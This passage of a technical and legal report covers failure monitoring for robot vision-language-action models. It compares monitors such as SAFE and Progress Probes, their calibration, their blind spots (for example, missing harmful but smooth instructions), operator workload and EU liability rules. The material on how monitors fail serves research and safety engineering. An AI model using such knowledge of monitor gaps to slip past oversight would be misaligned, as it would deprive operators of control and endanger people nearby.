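Motor commands are the easiest signal to get, because a monitor can read them without access to the model. Gupta counted how often three simulated policies reversed direction, since a policy that dithers tends to move back and forth. Such signals are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher value than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. Reversals scored between 0.79 and 0.93. Jerkiness scored 0.88 for a policy that picks its motions from a fixed set of codes, but only 0.41 for a diffusion policy, which moved smoothly even when it failed. Gupta calculated these values over whole runs, so they don't show how early an alarm would have come.

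A monitor can also compare the model's successive predictions. π0.7 executes only part of each action chunk, so each new prediction overlaps with the last. If the two disagree, the model may be uncertain about what to do. *SAFE* (2025) reports tests of STAC, a monitor that measures this disagreement, which scored 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks with the VLA π0-FAST and 0.48 with π0. STAC has to sample several predictions each time, and drawing ten samples instead of one took about 1.5 times as long with π0 and 2.2 times as long with π0-FAST. It can also miss a failure in which the robot consistently reaches for the wrong object, because the predictions agree.

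Progress towards the goal is another possible signal. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, labelled each moment of successful runs with the fraction of time remaining, then fitted a linear function to estimate this fraction from the activations of π0.5, the intermediate numbers its network computes when turning images into actions. If a task usually takes 40 seconds, the estimate should be about 0.5 after 20 seconds. If it is 0.8 instead, the robot is 0.3 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds its threshold.

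*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to raise an alarm before the robot takes a risky action. A detector rates how risky the current camera picture looks. A predictor then estimates how the proposed actions will change the scene, and the detector rates that prediction as well.

These signals all concern whether the robot will finish its task. If someone tells the robot to put a power bank on the cooktop and it does so smoothly and on schedule, nothing would trigger an alarm from a monitor trained on task outcomes.

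### How SAFE detects failures

The SAFE monitor uses the model's activations to estimate whether a run will fail. The idea came from plotting π0-FAST's activations during ten simulated tasks. Failed runs gathered in one region of the plot regardless of the task, and one run entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. The pattern was less clear for OpenVLA, whose failures formed several small clusters, and on a real arm the plot did not separate failures from successes.

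Each time the VLA makes a prediction, SAFE combines the activations from its last layer into one vector and feeds this to a small network with one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. Developers only have to label each training run as a success or a failure, not mark when it went wrong. Training typically takes less than a minute, and each check takes less than a millisecond.

In one simulator, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A monitor that only counted seconds would have appeared to detect failures perfectly, so the team compared scores at the point when each task's shortest run ended.

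In simulation, the SAFE monitor's average AUROC was about 0.82 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on held-out tasks. Tests on a real arm covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In those tests, the AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on unfamiliar ones. At 0.64, the monitor gives a successful run a higher failure score than a failed run more than a third of the time. *SAFE* suggests that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common.

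With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep, long before a person watching the video thought anything was wrong. Detecting failures this early would be very useful if it worked in practice. But a monitor could also do this by learning which starting scenes are difficult, which would help less in a kitchen it has no data from.

### Setting the alarm threshold

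Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold from successful runs. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these peaks. If the next successful run comes from the same mix of conditions, its peak is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among the others. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

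For *n* successful runs and a chosen false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest peak, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and a new successful run then satisfies

P(false alarm) ≤ α

SAFE changes the threshold during the run because the scores of successful runs also rise and fall. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. A successful run still stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α.

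This guarantee covers only successful runs. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet it, but would catch hardly any failures. The false alarm rate applies to each run, so at α = 5%, a robot that does 20 tasks an hour would average one false alarm an hour. Since *k* cannot be larger than *n*, a rate of 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

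### When the instruction is new

The calculation assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics. A new instruction can break this assumption. Suppose an engineer calibrates a warehouse robot's monitor on boxes, and a worker then asks for soft bags. The robot may regrip a bag several times before it succeeds, which raises the failure score. If 30 out of 100 successful runs with bags exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 30%, whatever rate the engineer chose, and more calibration runs with boxes would not help.

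*SAFE* calibrated its failure detector on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate was close to the promised rate on two of five benchmarks and higher on the other three. None of the comparison methods consistently achieved the promised rate either.

Several newer monitors address this problem. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE with training and calibration examples that vary the picture or the wording. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the first picture and the instruction to estimate what kind of unfamiliar situation the robot is in, then includes this estimate in its prediction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents VLA-TuG, which sets limits on missed failures as well as false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods.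 Even at best, they failed in about one run in seven, so a safety engineer cannot treat them as guaranteed.

It may be easier to detect that the calibration no longer applies. Gupta keeps a running total that rises by 0.95 when an action looks unusual compared with the calibration data and otherwise falls by 0.05, but never below zero. If one action in 20 is unusual, as expected, the rises and falls balance. If one in five is unusual, the total climbs until it triggers an alarm. The site could then collect at least 19 successful runs of the new task and recalibrate, though this brings back some of the setup work that instructing the robot was supposed to remove.

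### How the newer monitors compare

The table shows results from simulation. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested SAFE and their own monitor on the same runs of π0.5. For ReAP, the percentages of failures caught and good runs flagged were calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues report.

| Monitor and policy | What it reads | Good runs flagged | Failures caught | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
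| SAFE (version with memory), π0.5 | Activations | 5% | 72% | 53% of the way through |
| Progress Probes, π0.5 | Activations | 5% | 64% | 60% |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | Camera images, proposed actions | 27% | 81% | 33% |
| ReAP, π0 | Camera images, proposed actions | 5% | 78% | 40% |

(ReAP's times count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end.)

An alarm 60% of the way through a run can be too late to prevent the failure. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so a robot may have dropped a cup, for example, well before the alarm. Halfway through the run, SAFE had detected 37% of the failures and Progress Probes had detected 19%.

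ReAP warns earlier, but with OpenVLA it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues average their results over settings that allow a mean false-alarm rate of 15%. They calibrate the detector and the predictor separately, and either one can raise the alarm, so together they can allow up to 30%.

Progress Probes needs only successful runs for training, which are easier to collect than failures. It also did better than SAFE on unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, where its AUROC was 0.81 against 0.60 when the monitors scored each moment separately. But each task had only 20 test runs. For pouring coffee beans, the AUROC was 0.26 when the training data included the task and 0.84 when it did not. A monitor should not do much better on a task missing from its training data, so chance probably explains part of this difference.

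Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to fix a weakness in how SAFE learns. SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even those when the robot was doing fine. Their monitor instead learns to give the worst moment of a failed run a higher score than the worst moment of a successful one. It also learns to keep scores low before the sharpest rise and high after it. They tested both monitors on unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Their monitor reached 91% on tasks with cubes and 97% on kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE.

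Comparisons of failure monitors between papers are unreliable. When monitoring OpenVLA on the same ten simulated tasks, one version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 69% in Liu and colleagues' tests, but in Park and colleagues' tests it had 82% on familiar tasks and 78% on unfamiliar ones. The two teams used different threshold settings and perhaps divided the data differently. In both papers, the new monitor outperformed SAFE on the main measure.

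A large vision-language model could also watch the camera images, and adding one doesn't require access to the robot's own model. Park and colleagues tested one with eight billion parameters. It had a balanced accuracy of 71% and took 2.3 seconds per check, while their own monitor had a balanced accuracy of 84% and took a thousandth of a second.

An alarm can trigger an automatic correction instead of alerting a person. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each action chunk before the robot executes it and has the VLA generate another if the chunk looks bad. In tests, only 2% of the bad chunks passed the check. Yet the robot's average success rate rose only from 30.8% to 37.6%, perhaps because a weak policy often generates another bad chunk. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds, a large part of the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds that π0.7 spends on a chunk.

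### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a robot fails seriously in 1 task out of 1,000. Its monitor catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, which is better than any result in the table. Over 100,000 tasks, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 serious failures | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 other runs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, or 1.8%. In general, if a fraction *p* of tasks fails, the monitor catches a fraction *s* of the failures and it flags a fraction *f* of the good runs, the share of real alarms is

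p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Test results can hide how many of a monitor's alarms would be false in use, because test sets contain far more failures than a working robot should produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues used equal numbers of failed and successful runs, a mix in which 93 out of 100 alarms from their monitor would be real. If only 1 task in 1,000 failed, about one alarm in 80 would be real. Even if a monitor caught 97% of failures and raised false alarms on only 3% of successful runs, about three alarms in 100 would be real at that failure rate.

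In the original example, half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.09%. Conformal calibration at that rate needs about 1,100 successful runs, and the monitor would also miss more failures because its alarm threshold would be higher.

A slower check of each alarm by a large model may be more practical. If the model dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 14% of the remaining alarms would be real, but a failure would go unreported if either monitor missed it. These rates are optimistic, given that the model Park and colleagues tested was 71% accurate.

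### One person watching 100 robots

If 100 robots each do 20 tasks an hour, they do 2,000 tasks an hour in total. Two of these fail seriously, and the monitor catches 1.8 of them on average. It also raises 100 false alarms. The person on duty therefore gets an alarm about every 35 seconds, but a real one only every 33 minutes. The monitor misses one serious failure every five hours.

Whether one person can keep up with the alarms depends strongly on how long each takes to check. At 20 seconds each, the checks take 34 minutes of every hour, and if alarms arrive at random, each waits about 13 seconds on average. At 30 seconds each, the checks take 51 minutes, and the average wait rises to about 83 seconds because alarms pile up. At a minute each, the person falls further behind all day.

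This example counts only serious failures, but a monitor trained on task outcomes also flags ordinary ones, such as a dropped towel. If another 5% of tasks fail harmlessly and the monitor catches 90% of those too, the person gets about 85 more alarms an hour. Many of the robots that set off these alarms do need help, but the extra alarms make it harder to find the robot that is about to hurt someone.

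An operator who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. An operator watching a single robot rarely sees a serious failure. At 20 tasks an hour, one occurs about once in 50 hours, or once in six eight-hour shifts, and people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them the longer they watch. Shorter shifts help. To measure how well its operators catch failures, a company needs a test, such as inserting staged failures and counting how many they notice, as airports do by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

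A robot's autonomy rate limits how many robots one operator can serve. The laundry robot running π0.6 worked on its own 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon. If a person controlled it for the other 8%, one operator could serve at most 12 such robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time. If 12 robots needed help independently of each other, two or more would need it at once about 25% of the time. With six robots, this falls to 8%.

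One operator can supervise many more robots when the job is familiar and repetitive. Figure's robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without anyone intervening. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with up to one intervention every 67 hours, so 100 such robots would need at most 1.5 interventions an hour. An operator could handle that easily, as long as the customer did not give the robots other tasks.

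### Is there time to step in?

Suppose a person standing by the robot needs three-quarters of a second to notice a problem and press the emergency stop. At 250 millimetres per second, the speed limit for teaching a conventional robot, the arm moves 19 centimetres before it starts to brake. At 1 metre per second it moves 75 centimetres. A glass pushed off a counter 1 metre high reaches the floor in less than half a second, before the person can press the stop.

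To prevent an accident, a person on site has to act on signs that come before it, such as a gripper approaching a glass from the wrong side. People are often good at this, and they can also hear a child in the hallway or smell bleach in the toilet bowl, which a robot's cameras cannot detect. But a supervisor beside every robot costs as much as a worker, so this arrangement suits trials better than everyday use.

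A remote operator is slower to respond because the alarm has to reach them and wait in a queue, and they then have to understand what is happening in one room after watching another. Even with the 13-second average wait, they will be too late to catch a falling glass. Remote supervision is useful for harm that develops slowly, such as a tap left running or a pan left on a lit stove.

The operator's delay matters less if the robot pauses as soon as the alarm sounds and continues only when a person approves. In the example with 100 robots, each robot would pause about once an hour. If each check takes 20 seconds, the pause lasts 33 seconds including the wait for the operator, which is less than 1% of the robot's working time. If each check takes 30 seconds, the pause lasts almost two minutes, or about 3%. Pausing is a safe precaution for a wheeled robot holding a towel, but it may not be safe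 for a legged robot on the stairs or an arm holding a pot over a flame.

### Remote operators in the home

The owner of a NEO can book a remote operator from 1X, who controls the robot and sees what its cameras show. This helps with chores the owner expects to be difficult, but not with unexpected failures, unless someone also watches while the robot works alone or an alarm can call an operator at any time.

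Either arrangement reduces the household's privacy. PAISI describes a home robot as "a mobile camera and microphone" that has memorised the floor plan and the family's schedule. A household can point a fixed security camera away from the bathroom, but a robot has to look at whatever it is cleaning. The owner can agree to this when buying the robot, but guests and children usually have no say.

The false-alarm rate also determines how often strangers look into the home. Suppose a family gives its robot 30 tasks a day and the monitor flags 5% of the successful ones. If every alarm gave an operator access to the cameras, an operator could look into the home about 550 times a year when nothing was wrong. At a rate of 1 serious failure per 1,000 tasks, the family would have about 11 in the same year.

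The robot could instead pause and send the alarm to the owner, who may be in the next room, and call an operator only if the owner agrees or doesn't answer. Blurring people's faces and bodies in the video would also protect their privacy, but the operator may need to see exactly where a child's hand is. Small monitors such as SAFE take so little computing that they could run on the robot, so no video would have to leave the house until there was an alarm. A vision-language model on a company's server would have to receive images continuously.

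### Reading and steering a VLA

Monitors that use activations detect that something is wrong, but a supervisor would also like to know what the model is doing and to correct it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), by PAISI's founders, related the activations inside a VLA to words in its vocabulary and found directions that correspond to concepts such as speed. Strengthening one of these directions while the robot was running changed how it moved, without retraining.

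This is better evidence than a probe alone can provide, because a change in movement after an intervention shows that the direction affects the model's actions. A probe may find information in the activations that the model never uses. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), for example, recovered the link between words and objects with probes more than 99% of the time, so it places the fault in the later steps that lead to the action. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that robots have knowledge about hazards that does not affect their movements.

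*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines those later steps in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, another VLA. One of its methods, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another to find which ones change the output. If engineers could locate where a changed instruction stops affecting the action, they would know which part of the model to retrain.

Training on robot actions seems to make a model's activations more informative about whether a task is going well. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to π0.5 and to the vision-language model it was built from, and the AUROC was 0.93 for π0.5 and 0.88 for the original. But Karne and Balaji found that harmful instructions became harder to distinguish after robot training. A monitor based on activations may therefore be better at detecting that a task is going wrong than at detecting a harmful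 instruction.

VLA-TuG predicts whether a robot will fail and what type of failure it will be. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports that steering the robot with these predictions improves task success. But researchers who can adjust a robot's speed or grip are still far from being able to tell why it picked up a ring. PAISI cautions that many methods developed for language models may not work on diffusion-based action decoders. It also expects limited results from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features, because public robot datasets are small and narrow.

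### What an investigator can reconstruct

For a programmed cell, an investigator can read the program and compare it with what the arm did. For a robot that runs a VLA, the investigator depends on what the company recorded. Besides the instruction, the camera images and who was in control, the records should include:

- the model version, and settings in the prompt such as π0.7's quality score
- any subtask text and generated pictures
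- the random numbers from which the action decoder started
- the proposed action chunks, and the commands that reached the motors after any safety filter
- the monitor's score, its threshold and what happened after each alarm

With these records, the investigator can feed the same inputs to the same model and check that it proposes the same actions, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The investigator can then change one input at a time. If the robot threw away a ring, for example, the investigator can test whether it would have done so without the words "clear the table", or with the ring farther from the plate. Nobody can rerun a human worker's decision this way. The method covers only one action chunk at a time, because a different movement would have changed the camera images that followed.

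The recorded actions also help separate the model's mistakes from other faults. If the model proposed a safe movement and the motors received a different command, the investigator should examine the filter or the controller. If the command was also safe but the arm moved differently, the fault is probably mechanical.

Text and motor commands take up little space, and activations can be small too. A probe like that of Bhardwaj and colleagues uses about 2,000 numbers per prediction, or less than 50 megabytes an hour at three predictions a second. Video takes much more space, perhaps 3.6 gigabytes an hour for four compressed camera views.

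Video is also the record that households least want a company to keep. The robot could store the last ten minutes of video and save them permanently only after an alarm, a collision or a press of the stop button. That would cover most accidents that somebody notices at once. If the owner discovers a day later that a ring is missing, the robot will have overwritten the video, and the text log may contain only the words "clear the table".

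## Who is responsible under standards and law for behaviour that nobody scripted?

Under machinery law, the manufacturer states what the machine is for, assesses the risks of that use and designs protection against them. An employer who uses the machine for something else takes on more of the responsibility. When a worker gives an instructed robot a new job with a single sentence, the old risk assessment may stop applying without anyone noticing.

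Suppose a warehouse company owns a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot's maker and an integrator have approved it for moving closed boxes, and it runs on a model from a separate developer. A bottle breaks in an aisle, and a supervisor types "clear up the broken glass". The robot picks up a large shard and drops it on the way to the bin, and the shard cuts a worker kneeling nearby. The arm stays within its speed and force limits throughout.

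### When is an instruction a new application?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive of 2006 and sets new rules for the design of machines. Most of them apply from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The testing company Intertek confirms in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the EU's 2026 changes to its AI law did not move that date.

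The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application". It classes an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself as partly completed machinery. A robot sold to do whatever its owner asks fits neither definition well. In practice, its maker has to name some applications, because the required risk assessment starts with setting the machine's limits.

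Those limits include the intended use, which is the use described in the instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is any use that the instructions do not describe but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". If the manual mentions only boxes, clearing up glass is not an intended use. It is probably foreseeable misuse, though, because boxes in warehouses often contain bottles, bottles break, and the robot accepts any sentence as an instruction.

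The maker must also plan for foreseeable misuse. The regulation requires the maker first to design out the hazard if possible, then to add protection, and only then to warn users about the remaining risk. A line in the manual that excludes glass would therefore be a weak defence if the maker could have had the robot decline such requests or ask for confirmation.

It would be impractical to assess every new instruction. "Move the boxes on shelf B" involves the same hazards as the equivalent request for shelf A. A sensible test is whether the request adds a hazard that the existing assessment does not cover. A request involving broken glass adds sharp edges, small fragments that a gripper made for boxes may drop, and people who come to help with bare hands. The regulation does not state this test explicitly, but it follows from the purpose of a risk assessment. The test is difficult to apply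 because the supervisor has only a few seconds before pressing enter.

The robot maker has to consider foreseeable requests before the sale, and the integrator has to assess the application at the site. EU workplace law also requires employers to assess the risks of the work they assign and to provide equipment that suits it. So when the supervisor gave the robot a task outside its approval, the warehouse company was responsible for assessing that task, whether or not the supervisor knew.

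A household has no integrator and usually no employer. Its members can't be expected to write a risk assessment before asking a robot to clean the bathroom, so most of the responsibility stays with the maker. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to give non-professional users the essential safety information on paper. But owners of a home robot will predictably ask for almost anything, and a maker that advertises a robot for all household chores would find it hard to call any of them unforeseeable.

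### Gaps between the robot standards

Standards describe in more detail than the law how to make a robot safe. Compliance is generally voluntary, but if the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the EU legal requirements it covers.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself and, according to ISO (2025), does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access. Part 2 covers the integrator's work, so a warehouse company that decides on a new application by itself takes over the integrator's role, as the supervisor did in the glass case by typing a five-word instruction.

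ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things for people at home. Its 2014 edition lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards a maker must address. The maker can make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm a wrong one can do. Among published standards, this comes closest to addressing misread instructions.

None of these standards fully covers humanoids that work in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its description of a proposed new standard that ISO 13482 does not address industrial environments and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that have to balance actively.

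The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. It covers industrial robots that need constant control to stay upright, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, so it still had to pass further rounds of comment and voting before publication. An ordinary wheeled robot like the one in the glass case would instead fall under the general ISO safety standard for industrial mobile robots, which was at an even earlier stage. ISO has left the integration of applications to a later part of that standard.

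| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (2025) | Industrial robots and their integration | Places open to the public; risks of moving around | Published |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Industrial environments | Published |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Self-balancing robots | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Homes; dangerous loads | Committee draft in June 2026 |
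| General standard for industrial mobile robots | Other mobile robots in workplaces | Driverless trucks; self-balancing robots | Working draft in June 2026 |

Even when finished, the standard for humanoids may not cover broken glass. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft excludes loads whose nature can lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metal, acids, bases and radiating materials. Broken glass is not among these examples, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it is excluded.

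The United States is further along with standards for mobile robots. The R15.08 series covers the design of the robot and its integration into a system. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that Part 3, published in 2026, sets out the user's responsibilities for operating the robot safely at a particular site. A rule about who may give the robot a new task would fit naturally in Part 3.

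There is also disagreement about when machines need physical guards, which is important for robots that work among people and cannot do their jobs behind a fence. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, records a discussion of the revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment. The draft revision would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France argued in a discussion paper that this appeared incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only way to comply.

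### Does a typed sentence make someone a manufacturer?

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes over the manufacturer's obligations for whatever the change affects. They have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare on their own responsibility that the machine complies. If a new instruction counted as a substantial modification, the warehouse company would have taken on these obligations when the robot was told to clear glass.

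The definition makes this unlikely. A physical or digital modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

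The supervisor's instruction created a new hazard without changing the robot's hardware or software. The obvious remedies were a broom and a rule against asking the robot to handle glass, and neither would alter the safety control system. It makes more sense to treat the instruction as a use of the robot than as a modification, and to judge it by the rules on intended use and misuse.

A company that fine-tunes a robot's model can become the robot's manufacturer in law. Suppose the company records 200 demonstrations of clearing up glass and trains the model on them. This is clearly a digital change, and it brings in a new hazard. If the maker sells the robot with a fine-tuning service, it has arguably planned for such changes and remains the manufacturer. If the maker forbids fine-tuning, the company becomes the manufacturer only if the change requires a new guard or stability measure. But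 the best protection against dropped shards may be more training data or a different gripper. The definition of "substantial modification" was written for machines whose engineers answer a new hazard with a new guard, so a change that makes the robot much more dangerous could fall outside it.

Importers and distributors face a stricter test. They count as manufacturers if they sell the machine under their own name or modify it in a way that might affect its compliance. A reseller that replaced the robot's model with another would probably meet this test. A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Householders who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt, even if the modification is substantial.

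These rules mostly do not cover the model's developer. The regulation places its duties on manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors of machines and of related products such as safety components. Software can be a safety component if it carries out a safety function, its developer sells it separately, and the machine can work without it. A model that controls how a robot moves boxes does not qualify, because the robot cannot work without it. The robot maker is therefore responsible for a model it may not have trained, and it needs a contract to get test results or training information from the developer.

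### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Where relevant, the machines must also communicate what they are going to do and why, in a form their operators can understand.

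If these requirements apply to the robot in the glass case, its maker will struggle to comply, because the defined task was moving boxes and the robot did something else. The maker could define the task as whatever the user requests, but the risk assessment would then have to cover anything a user might request. The duty to communicate is also hard to meet for a robot run by a single VLA, though a robot that writes out its subtasks can at least display the next one.

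It is unclear whether the rules on self-evolving behaviour apply to these robots, because the regulation does not define the term. Most robot models' weights stay the same between updates, so in ordinary language the models do not evolve while they work. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance site, argues for a broader reading based on what the system is capable of, under which a model that learned before it was sold could still count. This interpretation has no official standing. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation with a part on AI, but it confirmed at the April meeting that the guide will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to decide.

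The same phrase also determines when an outside body must examine the machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require third-party assessment. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, for which the outside body examines only those systems. The other categories include vehicle lifts and certain guards, but not robots as such.

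The maker of a robot that stands behind a fence with an ordinary interlock can therefore declare compliance itself, even if a model with billions of parameters determines every movement. If the maker replaced the interlock with a camera and a learned detector for people, the detector might need outside assessment. A humanoid's learned balance controller might need it too, if the robot relies on that controller to sit down safely after a stop. The law requires much closer scrutiny of learned parts that protect people than of those that decide what the robot does, although the decision to pick up the shard led to the injury.

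The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. The regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the safety-related decisions made by software that ensures safety functions, and to keep the data for a year. Machines generally must keep logs of interventions and of safety software versions available for five years. An investigator of the glass accident could learn from these records that the speed limiter worked, but the records need not include the camera images or the model's proposed actions. The injured worker couldn't demand the records under this law, because it provides them only so that authorities can check compliance.

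Authorities can also ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand without ambiguity, and the weights of a VLA don't meet that definition. An authority could receive all the code that loads and runs the model and still be unable to tell from it why the robot gripped the glass.

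### What the AI Act still requires of robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Until 2026, AI in machinery was due to fall under both this law and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. It also postponed those duties, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

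The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

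| EU rules | Date |
|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products other than machinery that remain directly covered | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

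For about eighteen months, robot makers will work under the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on AI without the additional requirements. Even then, the additional requirements will apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. A model that moves boxes in a robot with conventional safety devices may not meet these conditions.

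The definition of a safety component is open to interpretation. The Omnibus explains that AI used only for automation or convenience has no safety function, but the definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The model in the case involving glass was there for automation, and its failure injured someone. It could therefore count as a safety component and still fall outside the high-risk category, because no outside body has to assess the robot.

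The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The maker of a humanoid that folds laundry could try to argue that it is a household appliance. If that argument succeeded, the regulation's rule about a robot's defined task would not apply to the humanoid. Its AI could come under the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 if it met the other conditions, because radio equipment is still in the part of the annex to which that Act applies directly.

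Makers also do not yet have all the standards they need. As of the April meeting, the European Commission and the standards bodies were reviewing about 670 standards for use under the new regulation and planned to mark where these do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Certificates issued by outside bodies under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a machine may need a supplementary certificate for AI or for protection against tampering. Several position papers contained requests for more time on the tampering rules, but the Commission did not foresee a delay.

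### Who pays for the injury?

Machinery law governs whether a robot may be sold, while liability law determines who compensates a worker it injures. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If a warehouse company bought its robot before then, the 1985 rules apply.

Under the directive, the worker must prove an injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The directive expressly treats software as a product, so the model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the robot maker. A court deciding whether the robot was defective considers the robot's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

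A worker would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a network with billions of weights. A court can order the company being sued to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The unclear phrase in the Machinery Regulation could therefore affect the worker's claim. If the robot counts as self-evolving, clearing glass was an action beyond its defined task, and the worker's lawyer could use that breach to establish the defect. The worker could also cite the general requirement that no piece a machine holds may fall.

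The robot maker would argue that the supervisor ignored the manual. If the misuse was foreseeable, this defence would probably fail, because under the directive a third party's contribution to an accident does not reduce the liability of the maker of a defective product. The maker could still try to recover part of the compensation from the warehouse company under national law. If the worker had typed the request and then reached under the gripper, the court could reduce the compensation because the worker was partly at fault.

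| Party | Part in the accident | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that gripped and dropped the shard | Few duties under machinery law; liable if the software was defective |
| Robot maker | Approved boxes but let the robot accept any request | Has to plan for foreseeable misuse; liable if the robot was defective |
| Integrator | Assessed the site for boxes | Exposed if it knew that the boxes contained bottles and ignored breakage |
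| Warehouse company | Gave the robot a task nobody had assessed | Responsible under workplace law |
| Supervisor | Typed the request | Normally acts for the company |

Small changes in the facts would change who is responsible. If the robot had given the prompt "This task is outside my approved use. Continue?" and the supervisor had confirmed, much more of the responsibility would fall on the warehouse company. If the maker's advertisements had presented the robot as able to clean up spills, the manual's limit to boxes would do little to protect the maker. If the developer had updated the model the night before, and the old version had always declined to touch glass, the worker's lawyers would focus on the update.

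### The same accident in the United States and China

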